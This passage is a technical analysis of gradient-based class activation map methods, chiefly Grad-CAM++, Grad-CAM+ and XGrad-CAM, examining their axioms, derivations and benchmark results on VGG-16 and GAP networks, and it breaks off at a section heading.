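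The small constant used to prevent division by zero can also make the two rules give different results. *MalariAI* computes the coefficient from the squared and cubed gradients and adds $\varepsilon$ to the denominator to prevent 0/0 where the gradient is zero. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.000001 and a gradient is 0.0001, the squared gradient is only a hundredth of $\varepsilon$, and the coefficient is about 0.01 instead of 1/2. Softmax gradients from a confident network can easily be this small. The simplified form $1/(2 + g^k_{ij} T_k)$ avoids this problem.

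### Other networks

Lerma and Lucas tested only VGG-16 and called for tests on other networks and datasets. No direct replication seems to exist, but the results in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* include an indirect one for GAP networks. Although the study does not mention Grad-CAM+, it tests LayerCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient if that gradient is positive. At the layer just before pooling, every gradient in a channel is the same, so LayerCAM gives the same heatmap as Grad-CAM+. GradCAM-E, another method in the study, keeps only the positive products of gradient and activation, so it also gives this heatmap if the activations are non-negative.

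The study used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and differentiated $S^c + \ln P^c$. For the 11 networks with GAP, the average drops are:

| Network | Grad-CAM (%) | Grad-CAM+ (%) | Grad-CAM++ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 18.73 | 19.84 | 19.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.84 | 14.26 | 14.27 |
| ResNet-101 | 12.83 | 13.18 | 13.17 |
| ResNet-152 | 12.44 | 12.59 | 12.62 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 12.19 | 12.59 | 12.54 |
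| MobileNet-V2 | 18.27 | 18.96 | 18.92 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 24.95 | 30.58 | 30.42 |
| Swin-T | 31.89 | 32.23 | 32.34 |
| Swin-S | 26.28 | 26.89 | 26.95 |
| Swin-B | 27.52 | 27.57 | 27.68 |
| Swin-L | 33.91 | 33.20 | 33.31 |

The average scores of Grad-CAM+ and Grad-CAM++ differ by at most 0.16 points, even on EfficientNet and the Swin transformers, whose activations can be negative. Similar averages could hide differences on single images, but the formula also predicts close agreement. In a GAP network, $g^k_{ij} T_k$ is the channel's contribution to the score. If 2,048 channels share a score of 20, the average contribution is about 0.01, which is tiny compared with the 2 it is added to in the Grad-CAM++ formula.

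These results support Lerma and Lucas's claim that the two rules are nearly the same, but not the idea that positive gradients make better heatmaps. Plain Grad-CAM has the lowest average drop on 10 of the 11 networks, usually by less than a point. In VGG-16, the ReLU removes only the negative part of a gradient map. In a GAP network, the whole gradient map has one sign, so the ReLU either changes nothing or removes the whole channel, including any evidence against the class.

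## XGrad-CAM: weights derived from sensitivity and conservation

Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM+ both change Grad-CAM by discarding negative gradients. XGrad-CAM keeps every gradient with its sign, but changes how much each position counts in the average. A position counts in proportion to its activation:

$$w_k^{\text{XGrad-CAM}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\, g^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}}$$

Positions where the channel's pattern is absent don't affect this weight. The earlier channel with activations (3, 0) and gradients (1, −1), which Grad-CAM leaves out of the heatmap, gets a weight of 3/3 = 1. The XGrad-CAM weight exceeds the mean gradient when large gradients and large activations tend to occur at the same positions.

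Fu and colleagues derived the formula from two axioms that they want the weights to satisfy. Their argument works well if the part of the network above the target layer is close to linear. In other networks, the two axioms can contradict each other, and the formula may satisfy neither.

### The two axioms

Let $T_k$ be the total of channel $k$'s activations, as before. The channel then adds $w_k T_k$ to the sum of the heatmap's values. Let $S^c_{\setminus k}$ be the class score after the whole of channel $k$ has become zero. Sensitivity requires, for every channel,

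$$w_k T_k = S^c - S^c_{\setminus k}$$

Conservation requires

$$\sum_k w_k T_k = S^c$$

Suppose the class score is 10, and setting one channel to zero lowers it to 7. Sensitivity requires that channel's values in the heatmap to add up to 3. Conservation requires the values from all the channels to add up to 10. If removing a channel raises the score, sensitivity gives that channel a negative weight.

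Fu and colleagues justify sensitivity by the intuition that a channel is important if removing it lowers the score a lot. They add conservation so that the feature maps, rather than "other unexplained factors", account for most of the score.

Both axioms apply to the weighted sum before the final ReLU. The earlier map (4, −2, 1, 0) sums to 3, so it would satisfy conservation for a score of 3, but after the ReLU it sums to 5.

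Like the CAM equation in the Grad-CAM++ derivation, conservation barely constrains the displayed heatmap. If the score and the sum of the heatmap's values are both positive, multiplying all the weights by the same positive constant is enough to satisfy conservation. Only sensitivity restricts the ratios between the weights.

### A weaker axiom with the same name

Fu and colleagues cite *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) as the source of their sensitivity axiom, but the original axiom is much weaker. It applies when an input differs from a baseline, such as a black image, in a single feature and the network gives the two different outputs. That feature must then receive a non-zero attribution, or share of the credit for the output.

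If removing a feature lowers the score by 3, the original axiom allows an attribution of 0.001 or even −5, but Fu and colleagues require exactly 3. The original axiom also applies only when every other feature already matches the baseline. With a baseline of zero, it covers only inputs with a single non-zero feature, whereas the XGrad-CAM version applies to every channel for every image.

Sundararajan and colleagues have a requirement similar to conservation, called completeness, under which the attributions must add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline. Completeness implies their sensitivity axiom, because a feature that is the only difference between the input and the baseline must receive the whole change in output. XGrad-CAM's stronger sensitivity axiom does not follow from conservation and can conflict with it.

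XGrad-CAM does not always satisfy even the weaker axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues used the earlier score $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A)$ at $A = 2$ to show that the gradient can be zero for a feature that matters. XGrad-CAM gives this feature zero weight because its weight is a weighted average of gradients, which are all zero here.

### The class score as gradient times activation

The derivation relies on an identity for networks whose only nonlinearity, apart from pooling, is the ReLU:

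$$S^c = \sum_k \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\, g^k_{ij} + \varepsilon$$

The class score equals the sum of each activation times its gradient, plus a term $\varepsilon$ that comes from the biases in the layers above.

The explanation starts with a single ReLU. Its output equals its input with a slope of 1 when the input is positive, and both output and slope are 0 when the input is negative, so the output is always the slope times the input. This also holds for max pooling, which outputs its largest input, with a slope of 1 for that input and 0 for the others. A convolutional or fully connected layer multiplies its inputs by weights, which are its slopes, and adds a bias to each unit. Every unit's output is therefore the sum of its inputs times their slopes, plus a bias that is zero for ReLU and pooling units.

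Fu and colleagues apply this rule one layer at a time, starting from the class score and working down. The score is a sum of slopes times inputs plus a bias, and each of those inputs is itself a sum of slopes times inputs plus a bias. Substituting one into the other multiplies the slopes along each path through the network. By the chain rule, adding up these products gives the gradient of the score with respect to the lower layer. Each layer also leaves behind its biases, multiplied by the gradients of the score with respect to its units. If $u$ stands for a unit above the target layer and $b_u$ for its bias, these leftovers are

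$$\varepsilon = \sum_u \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial u}\, b_u$$

For example, take a network with two channels of one position each, with activations $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, and let the class score be

$$S = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3a - b + 1) - 0.5$$

The ReLU's input is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, so the score is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. The gradients are 6 for $a$ and −2 for $b$, and the activations times the gradients add up to 6 − 4 = 2. The bias of 1 inside the ReLU has a gradient of 2 and the final bias of −0.5 has a gradient of 1, so $\varepsilon$ is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and 2 + 1.5 equals the score of 3.5.

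The identity is exact at every layer of such a network. Fu and colleagues published a script that subtracts both terms from the class score for any image and class, and the result should be zero. Batch normalization also fits the identity, because in a trained network it only multiplies each value by a constant and adds another constant. Smooth activation functions do not fit it, so the identity fails for most vision transformers.

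### Solving for the weights

Fu and colleagues look for weights that violate the two axioms as little as possible. They add up the sizes of all the violations:

$$\phi = \sum_k \Big|\,S^c - S^c_{\setminus k} - w_k T_k\Big| + \Big|\,S^c - \sum_k w_k T_k\Big|$$

The first sum measures violations of sensitivity and the last term measures the violation of conservation. To apply the identity, write $C_k$ for the sum of activation times gradient over channel $k$. The score is then $\sum_k C_k + \varepsilon$. Applying the identity again to the network with channel $k$ set to zero, and subtracting, gives

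$$S^c - S^c_{\setminus k} = C_k + \zeta_k$$

where $\zeta_k$ collects everything else that changes when the channel disappears. Substituting both expressions gives

$$\phi = \sum_k \big|\,C_k - w_k T_k + \zeta_k\big| + \Big|\sum_k \big(C_k - w_k T_k\big) + \varepsilon\Big|$$

Fu and colleagues then drop $\zeta_k$ and $\varepsilon$. What remains is zero if $w_k T_k = C_k$ for every channel, so

$$w_k = \frac{C_k}{T_k}$$

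which is the XGrad-CAM weight. Unlike the derivation of Grad-CAM++, this one makes no invalid step in the algebra. Its weak point is the decision to drop two terms, which is an approximation that experiments can check.

Without those terms, the two axioms agree because each channel contributes $C_k$ and the score is the sum of these contributions. The approximation therefore treats the network as linear in the feature maps, with no biases.

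The result also matches a pattern in earlier work on axioms. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove that any method satisfying completeness, linearity (the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of their attributions) and a weak form of sensitivity gives the gradient times the input's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that is zero for linear models. They regard such axioms as too restrictive, partly because the known faults of multiplying gradients by inputs may carry over to every method that satisfies them.

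A channel with no activation anywhere has $T_k = 0$, which makes its weight 0/0. Fu and colleagues' code adds 0.000001 to the denominator, so the weight becomes zero. This doesn't affect the heatmap, because the channel contributes nothing to it.

Negative activations are a more serious problem. When every activation is zero or positive, the weight always lies between the channel's smallest and largest gradients. But with activations (3, −2.9) and gradients (1, −1), the numerator is 5.9 and the denominator is 0.1, so the weight is 59 and the channel's values in the heatmap are 177 and −171.1. These still add up to 5.9, so checking the channel's total would not reveal the problem. Applying XGrad-CAM to a layer without a final ReLU may therefore produce a heatmap dominated by a few channels.

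### The terms the derivation drops

Written out, the term dropped from the sensitivity part is

$$\zeta_k = \sum_{m \neq k}\sum_{i,j}\big(g^m_{ij} - \tilde g^m_{ij}\big) A^m_{ij} + \varepsilon - \tilde\varepsilon$$

where $\tilde g^m_{ij}$ and $\tilde\varepsilon$ are the gradients and bias term after channel $k$ has become zero. If removing the channel switches no units on or off in the layers above, the gradients stay the same and $\zeta_k$ is zero. If it does switch units, both parts can change.

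In the two-channel example, setting $a$ to zero lowers the ReLU's input from 2 to −1. The ReLU then outputs 0, so the score falls from 3.5 to −0.5.

| Quantity | Channel $a$ | Channel $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Fall in score when the channel is removed | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| $\zeta_k$ | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Based on the gradient, removing $a$ should lower the score by 6, but the score stops falling once the ReLU is off. In $\zeta_a$, the change in the gradient with respect to $b$ from −2 to 0 contributes −4, and the change in the bias term from 1.5 to −0.5 contributes 2. The XGrad-CAM weights of 6 and −2 therefore give channel $a$ a total of 6 instead of 4, and the heatmap a total of 2 instead of 3.5.

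Fu and colleagues checked whether the dropped terms are small in practice. They ran 1,000 images through AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception-v3 and ResNet-101. For each network, they used the last layer with spatial positions and the class the network ranked first. They divided the size of $\varepsilon$ by the size of the score, and the total size of the $\zeta_k$ by the total size of the score changes from removing each channel. Both ratios were small on average for all five networks. For VGG-16, their later test of the axioms implies averages of about 5% for $\varepsilon$ and 8.5% for $\zeta_k$.

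Two of the five networks were almost certain to pass this check. Inception-v3 and ResNet-101 end in global average pooling (GAP) and a linear layer, so the score is linear in the last feature maps. Removing a channel therefore cannot switch any unit on or off, so every $\zeta_k$ is exactly zero, and $\varepsilon$ is the linear layer's bias for the class. At this layer, XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM both give CAM's weights. The check is therefore mainly evidence about AlexNet and the two VGG networks, where fully connected layers with ReLUs follow the feature maps.

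A small overall ratio can also hide large errors in individual channels. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this but say that these channels are usually unimportant, since removing them barely affects the score. They illustrate this with the individual channels of VGG-16 for one image. Their answer is reasonable, because an error that is large only relative to a tiny effect should matter little for the heatmap.

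The check covers only the top class, but users often ask about others, such as the dog in a picture that the network labels "cat". A lower-ranked class may have a score so close to zero that even a modest $\varepsilon$ exceeds it. How well XGrad-CAM satisfies conservation for such classes remains untested.

The argument weakens at earlier layers for two reasons. First, the bias term sums contributions from every layer above the target layer. In VGG-16, fifteen layers with biases follow the first convolutional layer, compared with three after the last. Second, more ReLUs lie between the feature maps and the score, so removing a channel is more likely to switch some of them on or off. Fu and colleagues found that $\varepsilon$ is large compared with the score in VGG-16's shallow layers. XGrad-CAM can still compute weights there, but they may be far from satisfying either axiom.

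### When the axioms conflict

Even with the exact values of $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta_k$, no weights may satisfy both axioms. Take two channels $a$ and $b$ of one position each, with

$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

and $a = b = 1$. The score is 1. Removing either channel lowers it to zero, so each removal costs 1. Sensitivity requires each channel's total to be 1, which makes the heatmap's total 2, but conservation requires a total of 1.

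The conflict arises because the score needs both channels, so sensitivity gives each one full credit and the same unit of score counts twice. When either channel alone is enough, sensitivity can instead give too little credit. If $S = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$ and both activations are again 1, the score is 1 and stays at 1 when one channel is removed. Sensitivity therefore gives both channels zero, which makes the heatmap blank, while conservation still requires a total of 1. XGrad-CAM also produces a blank heatmap here because both gradients are zero. This case is plausible because trained networks often have several channels that respond to overlapping evidence.

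With 512 channels, sensitivity gives 512 equations for 512 weights, which fixes the weight of every active channel. Conservation adds one more equation with no unknowns left to adjust, so it holds only if the decreases in score from removing each channel happen to add up to the score itself. In terms of the omitted quantities, this condition is $\sum_k \zeta_k = \varepsilon$.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* makes a related argument using a property called sensitivity-$n$. A method satisfies it if the attributions of any $n$ features add up to the change in output when those features are removed together. With channels as features, Fu and colleagues' sensitivity is the case $n = 1$, and completeness with a baseline of zero is the case where $n$ is the total number of features. The study proves that none of the five methods it compares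 can satisfy the property for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature isn't enough to describe how features interact.

The study also removed random sets of input features from about a thousand examples per dataset and measured how well each method's scores predicted the change in output. One method scores each feature by removing it alone, so it satisfies sensitivity-1 exactly, but its predictions became steadily worse as the sets grew. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input, predicted better for large sets in the more complex networks. Choosing sensitivity over conservation therefore favours the effects of single channels over the combined effects of many.

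Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the conflict because their sensitivity axiom is weaker. In the first example above, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each channel 0.5. These values add up to 1, as completeness requires, although removing either channel lowers the score by 1. The weaker axiom does not apply here because two features differ from the baseline.

Conservation also causes a problem because it has no baseline. Suppose a network gives a class a score of 5 for every image. No channel affects the score, so sensitivity sets every channel's total to zero, but conservation requires the heatmap to add up to 5. Taimeskhanov and Garreau use such a constant function to prove that completeness without a baseline contradicts even the mild requirement that features with no effect get no credit.

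A less artificial case has the same cause. Adding 100 to the final bias of every class changes neither the probabilities nor XGrad-CAM's weights, but it makes the heatmap's total wrong by a further 100. Requiring the heatmap to add up to the drop in the score when all channels are set to zero would fix both problems. It would not resolve the conflict for $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, because the score with both channels set to zero is already zero.

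Fu and colleagues do not discuss such examples, but they claim only that XGrad-CAM satisfies the axioms "as much as possible". Even this is stronger than the derivation supports. Moving a channel's total away from the cost of removing it increases the sensitivity violation by the size of the move, and reduces the conservation violation by at most the same amount. Weights that satisfy sensitivity exactly therefore always give the smallest possible value of $\phi$:

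$$w_k = \frac{S^c - S^c_{\setminus k}}{T_k}$$

Fu and colleagues use the same formula for Ablation-CAM, an earlier method that sets each channel to zero in turn and records how much the score falls. By their criterion, Ablation-CAM is an exact solution in every network, and XGrad-CAM approximates it. XGrad-CAM is faster because it needs only one backward pass, while Ablation-CAM needs an extra forward pass for every channel, or 512 for VGG-16.

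The criterion may also have several solutions. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ at $a = b = 1$, XGrad-CAM's weights of (1, 1) satisfy sensitivity but violate conservation by 1. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) satisfy conservation but violate sensitivity by 0.5 for each channel, for a total of 1. Weights of (1, 0) also satisfy conservation, but they leave channel $b$ out of the heatmap and violate sensitivity by 1 for that channel. Because the criterion counts both kinds of violation equally, it does not favor any of these sets of weights.

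By contrast, for the score $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A)$ at $A = 2$, a weight of 0.5 satisfies both axioms, but XGrad-CAM gives a weight of zero and violates each by 1. The formula can therefore violate the axioms even when a single weight would satisfy both.

### Footprints and positions

In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' footprint example, with activations and gradients of 1 at 15, 4 and 2 positions, XGrad-CAM gives the three channels weights of

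$$\frac{15}{15} = 1, \qquad \frac{4}{4} = 1, \qquad \frac{2}{2} = 1$$

XGrad-CAM uses ordinary gradients to produce the equal weights that Grad-CAM++ was designed to give. If the gradient at the active positions is 0.01 or 10 instead of 1, all three weights become 0.01 or 10 and remain equal. The Grad-CAM++ formula makes them equal only when the gradients are large. XGrad-CAM also has no arbitrary constant like the one in the Grad-CAM++ derivation.

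If the class score is the sum of the activations at the 21 active positions, sensitivity and conservation both hold exactly. The channels' activations total 15, 4 and 2. Removing a channel lowers the score by that channel's total, and the three totals add up to the score of 21. In this example, the channels' contributions give them equal weights, so no separate correction for area is needed.

Broad and narrow patterns can still get different weights in real networks. VGG-16, for example, pools 2 × 2 blocks after its last convolutional layer. Suppose that in one block, one channel has an activation of 2 at a single position and another has an activation of 2 at all four. If the gradient is 1 at the position that the pooling keeps and 0 at the others, the XGrad-CAM weights are 1 and 0.25. Both channels add a total of 2 to the heatmap, but the broader pattern spreads it over four positions at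 0.5 each. The equal totals agree with sensitivity, since removing either channel lowers the class score by the same amount.

Neither axiom determines how credit is distributed within a channel. In the earlier example, with activations (2, 4) and fully connected weights of 1 and −0.4, the score is 0.4. XGrad-CAM's weight is 0.4/6, or about 0.067, and its heatmap is (0.133, 0.267). The heatmap values add up to 0.4, so sensitivity and conservation both hold exactly. However, the second position is brighter even though it lowered the score, as also happens with Grad-CAM.

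XGrad-CAM in effect sums activation times gradient over a channel, then spreads the total across the positions in proportion to their activations. HiResCAM leaves each product where it occurred, so its map for this example is (2, −1.6), which has the same total but the correct sign at each position. Both maps therefore meet the same requirements on channel totals.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* gives a theoretical reason to keep each product of activation and gradient at its own position. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. The paper treats positions as players and approximates the network as linear, using its gradients at the current input. Each position's Shapley value is then the sum over channels of activation times gradient, which is HiResCAM's value before the final ReLU.

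The same calculation with channels as players gives each channel the total $C_k$, as in XGrad-CAM. Under the linear approximation, XGrad-CAM therefore divides the credit fairly among channels, while HiResCAM divides it fairly among positions. According to the study, noisy or vanishing gradients can make these values inaccurate, whereas the feature maps preserve the image's spatial structure more reliably. Scaling whole feature maps, as XGrad-CAM does, may therefore produce a more stable heatmap even when it assigns some of the credit to the wrong positions.

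### Axioms that XGrad-CAM does not satisfy

Fu and colleagues list two further axioms from earlier work and acknowledge that gradient-based CAM methods generally break both. One of these, continuity, requires nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs to have nearly identical explanations. If the score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(A - 1)$, the weight is 0 at an activation of 0.99 and 1 at an activation of 1.01, so the heatmap's value jumps from 0 to 1.01 although the score rises only from 0 to 0.01.

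Implementation invariance requires two networks to have the same explanations if they give the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that ordinary gradients with respect to the image's pixels satisfy this requirement. Methods that use feature maps do not, because networks can compute the same function with different internal activations.

For example, shifting the pattern inside a filter by one position shifts its feature map, and shifting the next layer's weights to match restores the original score. Apart from edge effects, the network computes the same function, but the heatmap has moved. Fu and colleagues attribute the violation to the methods' dependence on the choice of layer.

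Later descriptions often get the axioms wrong. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* gives the correct formula for XGrad-CAM but lists its axioms as "sensitivity, implementation invariance, and graduality". This omits conservation and includes an axiom that Fu and colleagues say the method breaks. The survey also says that choosing or tuning the axioms often requires expertise, but the published formula has nothing to tune. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* gives the method's aims as sensitivity and consistency, also omitting conservation.

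## XGrad-CAM: tests against the other rules

Fu and colleagues measured how closely XGrad-CAM satisfies sensitivity and conservation in a trained network. They also tested whether people can tell from a heatmap which class it explains, and how much the network's confidence falls when a mask hides the highlighted pixels. All the tests used the last spatial layer of VGG-16, where Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM can differ, unlike in GAP networks.

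*Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) proposed removing each channel in turn and measuring the fall in the class score. Fu and colleagues included this method for comparison, but divided each fall by the channel's total activation, which makes the method satisfy sensitivity exactly.

That division is a change to the original method, which, according to Fu and colleagues, divides by roughly the class score. The class score is the same for every channel, so in the footprint example, with 15, 4 and 2 active positions, the original weights would be in the ratio 15:4:2, as in Grad-CAM. The modified weights are equal. The results below are for the modified version.

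| Method | Sensitivity violation (lower is better) | Conservation violation (lower is better) | Share of correct answers about the class | Confidence drop under masking (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.313 | 0.303 | 0.709 | 0.469 | 0.021 |
| Grad-CAM++ | far above 1 | far above 1 | 0.308 | 0.494 | 0.022 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0 | 0.145 | 0.700 | 0.484 | 0.735 |
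| XGrad-CAM | 0.085 | 0.051 | 0.702 | 0.491 | 0.021 |

XGrad-CAM is as fast as Grad-CAM, and Ablation-CAM takes 35 times as long. Ablation-CAM still takes less than a second for a single image, but about 10 hours for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, compared with 18 minutes for XGrad-CAM.

### Violations of the axioms

For one image, the sensitivity violation is

$$\frac{\sum_k \big|\,S^c - S^c_{\setminus k} - w_k T_k\big|}{\sum_k \big|\,S^c - S^c_{\setminus k}\big|}$$

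The numerator adds up the differences between each channel's total in the heatmap and the fall in score when that channel is removed. The denominator adds up the sizes of the falls. The conservation violation is the difference between the class score and the heatmap's total, divided by the size of the score:

$$\frac{\big|\,S^c - \sum_k w_k T_k\big|}{|S^c|}$$

Fu and colleagues averaged both quantities over the ImageNet validation images, using the class that VGG-16 ranked first.

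Suppose removing three channels separately lowers the class score by 5, lowers it by 3 and raises it by 2, and the channels' totals in the heatmap are 4, 3 and −1. The totals differ from the falls of 5, 3 and −2 by 1, 0 and 1. These differences add up to 2 and the absolute values of the falls add up to 10, so the sensitivity violation is 2/10, or 0.2. If the class score is 7.5, the heatmap's total of 6 is 1.5 too low, so the conservation violation is 1.5/7.5, also 0.2. A blank heatmap would have a violation of 1 on both measures.

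Grad-CAM's channel totals therefore differ from the measured falls by about 31% of the falls' combined size, and XGrad-CAM's differ by 8.5%. This improvement is large, but it doesn't independently support the derivation, because XGrad-CAM's violations consist exactly of the two terms that Fu and colleagues dropped. The figures repeat their earlier finding that those terms are small.

XGrad-CAM's two violations add up to 0.136, slightly less than Ablation-CAM's 0.145. This does not mean that XGrad-CAM fits the axioms better overall, because the two measures have different denominators and Ablation-CAM exactly solves Fu and colleagues' original criterion. Ablation-CAM violates conservation because the effects of removing single channels do not quite add up to the score.

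Grad-CAM++ does worse than a blank heatmap on both measures, but much of this comes from how large its weights are. They are about 98 times as large as Grad-CAM+'s in a layer with 196 positions, by Lerma and Lucas's approximation. Multiplying the heatmap totals in the example by 98 raises both violations from 0.2 to 77.4 but doesn't change the displayed heatmap.

A fairer test would first multiply each method's weights for an image by whatever constant gives the smallest violation. The conservation rule would then test almost nothing. The sensitivity violation could not exceed 1, because a constant of zero produces the blank heatmap, whose sensitivity violation is 1.

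Grad-CAM++ would still violate sensitivity after this correction, because its weights cannot be negative. In the example, it could not match the channel whose removal raises the score by 2, so that channel alone would add at least 2/10 to the violation at any scale. Fu and colleagues report only that the violations are far above 1, so we cannot tell how much would remain.

Scale may also explain part of Grad-CAM's violation of sensitivity. If the target layer comes before VGG-16's last pooling step, most gradients are zero. For example, a channel might consist of one 2 × 2 block with activations (4, 2, 1, 1) and gradients (1, 0, 0, 0). If the score is linear, removing the channel lowers it by 4, so sensitivity requires the channel's weighted activations to sum to 4. Grad-CAM's weight is 0.25, which gives 0.25 × 8 = 2. XGrad-CAM's weight is 0.5, which gives the required 4.

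If every channel fell short by the same proportion, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM would produce identical displayed heatmaps despite their different violations. A uniform shortfall of about 30% would explain why Grad-CAM's two figures are so close, but other patterns of error could produce the same averages. The improvement from 0.313 to 0.085 therefore does not show how much the displayed heatmaps changed.

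### Telling two classes apart

To test class discrimination, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 training images and chose 100 validation images that contain objects of exactly two classes. Each method produced one visualization per class for each image. Five people chose which class each visualization highlighted. They could also answer "both" or "none", which counted as wrong.

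Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM and XGrad-CAM did about equally well. If all five people judged every visualization, each method received 1,000 answers, and Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM differed by about seven correct answers. Grad-CAM++ received about 400 fewer correct answers than the others, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Selvaraju and colleagues had run a similar study in which 43 people gave a total of nine ratings for each of 90 image-class pairs. The two studies collected about the same number of answers per method, but the XGrad-CAM study had only five participants. If one of them tended to answer "both" whenever a second object was faintly visible, this would affect a fifth of the results.

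The people saw "guided" heatmaps instead of ordinary ones. To make them, Fu and colleagues enlarged each heatmap and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by the output of Guided Backprop. Guided Backprop applies the guided ReLU rule from the Grad-CAM ablations all the way back to the pixels, which brings out fine details such as fur and outlines.

In their appendix, Fu and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. The extra detail helps people answer more quickly and accurately, and the guided version keeps the original heatmap's ability to separate classes. They support the second reason with example images.

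The second reason holds when the heatmap is zero on the other object, because the product is then zero too. It is less convincing when the heatmap has a low but nonzero value there. Suppose a heatmap for "cat" is 1 on the cat and 0.4 on the dog, and Guided Backprop gives 0.5 on the cat and 1 on the dog. Their product is 0.5 on the cat and 0.4 on the dog, so the two animals look almost equally prominent. Grad-CAM++ spreads its brightness more evenly than Grad-CAM, so this effect could have given it a worse result than a test with ordinary heatmaps would have.

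The appendix shows more examples in which Grad-CAM++ highlights objects of the wrong class. Given these examples and the size of the gap, the weakness is probably real, at least in VGG-16.

### How other classes enter the heatmap

Discarding negative gradients is a plausible cause. Suppose the user asks about "cat" in a picture of a cat and a dog. Consider only two positions, one on each animal, and three channels that respond to cats, to dogs and to fur:

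| Channel | Activations (cat, dog) | Gradients of the "cat" score (cat, dog) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (4, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Dog | (0, 4) | (0.2, −0.6) |
| Fur | (2, 2) | (0.4, 0.2) |

Each rule turns these gradients into three weights:

| Method | Weights (cat, dog, fur) | Weighted sum on the cat | Weighted sum on the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.5, −0.2, 0.3 | 2.6 | −0.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.248, 0.071, 0.183 | 1.36 | 0.65 |
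| XGrad-CAM | 0.6, −0.6, 0.3 | 3.0 | −1.8 |

Under Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM, the dog channel has a negative weight. It cancels the brightness the fur channel adds to the dog, and the final ReLU sets the negative sum to zero. Grad-CAM++ discards the gradient of −0.6 and keeps the gradient of 0.2, which belongs to a position where the dog channel is not active. The dog channel therefore brightens the dog, which ends up about half as bright as the cat.

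The sign of the weights explains why Grad-CAM++ separates classes poorly better than its violations of the axioms, which Fu and colleagues suggest may be the cause. A method that cannot give negative weights breaks sensitivity and also cannot subtract evidence for other classes. Among the other three methods, larger violations do not correspond to worse class discrimination. Grad-CAM violates sensitivity nearly four times as much as XGrad-CAM, yet people identified the class equally often with both.

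Fu and colleagues did not include Grad-CAM+, which would provide a direct test because it also discards negative gradients but has no pixel coefficients. If discarding negative gradients explains Grad-CAM++'s poor results, Grad-CAM+ should do about as badly.

### Masking the highlighted pixels

The confidence test used the ImageNet validation images. Fu and colleagues hid the pixels in the brightest 20% of each heatmap, then measured the relative fall in the network's confidence in its top class. A larger fall indicates a better heatmap, because hiding what the network relied on should reduce its confidence. Unlike average drop, the measure subtracts any rise in confidence instead of counting it as zero.

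The mask does not hide all the selected pixels equally. If $I$ is a pixel's value, $H$ is the heatmap's value there and $\mu$ is the mean used to normalize the network's input, the masked value is

$$\tilde I = (1 - H)\,I + H\mu$$

If the mean is 120, a pixel of 200 becomes 120 where the heatmap is 1 and 160 where it is 0.5. Two methods can therefore select the same pixels and get different results, because the more evenly bright heatmap hides them more. This favours Grad-CAM++, which had the largest drop.

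XGrad-CAM's drop is 2.2 percentage points larger than Grad-CAM's. With so many images, the difference is probably not due to chance, but it is small, and more uniform brightness could account for some of it. Fu and colleagues do not report the drop for randomly placed masks, so it is unclear how much of the 47 to 49% drop comes simply from hiding part of the image.

Fu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that XGrad-CAM "significantly improves" on Grad-CAM's visualizations, and describe Grad-CAM as not good enough at locating the object. These claims are too strong for a gain of 2.2 points on one network, especially since people in the other test identified the class no more often with XGrad-CAM. Their paper also shows examples in which XGrad-CAM covers more of an object. The masking test does not check this, because it does not compare the heatmap with the object's true position.

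Keeping the brightest pixels instead of hiding them changes the order of the methods. In the supplement to their paper, Desai and Ramaswamy (2020) gave VGG-16 only the top 30% or 50% of pixels and measured the average drop in confidence, where lower is better:

| Pixels kept | Ablation-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38.85 | 43.36 | 60.01 |
| 50% | 34.45 | 40.28 | 53.29 |

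Desai and Ramaswamy argue that Grad-CAM++ won its original tests because its heatmaps covered a larger area, an advantage that disappears when each method keeps the same number of pixels. But Wang and colleagues also kept half the pixels on VGG-16, and found Grad-CAM++ slightly ahead of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ also did better in Desai and Ramaswamy's own test on AlexNet with 20% of the pixels, where its average drop was 78.16%, compared with 80.65% for Grad-CAM. The large gap they found between the two methods on VGG-16 may therefore depend on details of the software or the test.

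Hiding and keeping pixels can also give different results. Suppose a network recognizes a dog only when it sees both the head and the body. Hiding the head lowers its confidence sharply, so a heatmap that highlights only the head does well in Fu and colleagues' test. The same heatmap does badly in Desai and Ramaswamy's test because the network can't recognize the dog from the head alone.

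## The rules computed side by side

Experiments on trained networks rarely isolate the effect of the weighting rule, because the masking, threshold and software also affect the result. A small calculation can hold everything fixed except the gradients.

### Four channels with the same mean gradient

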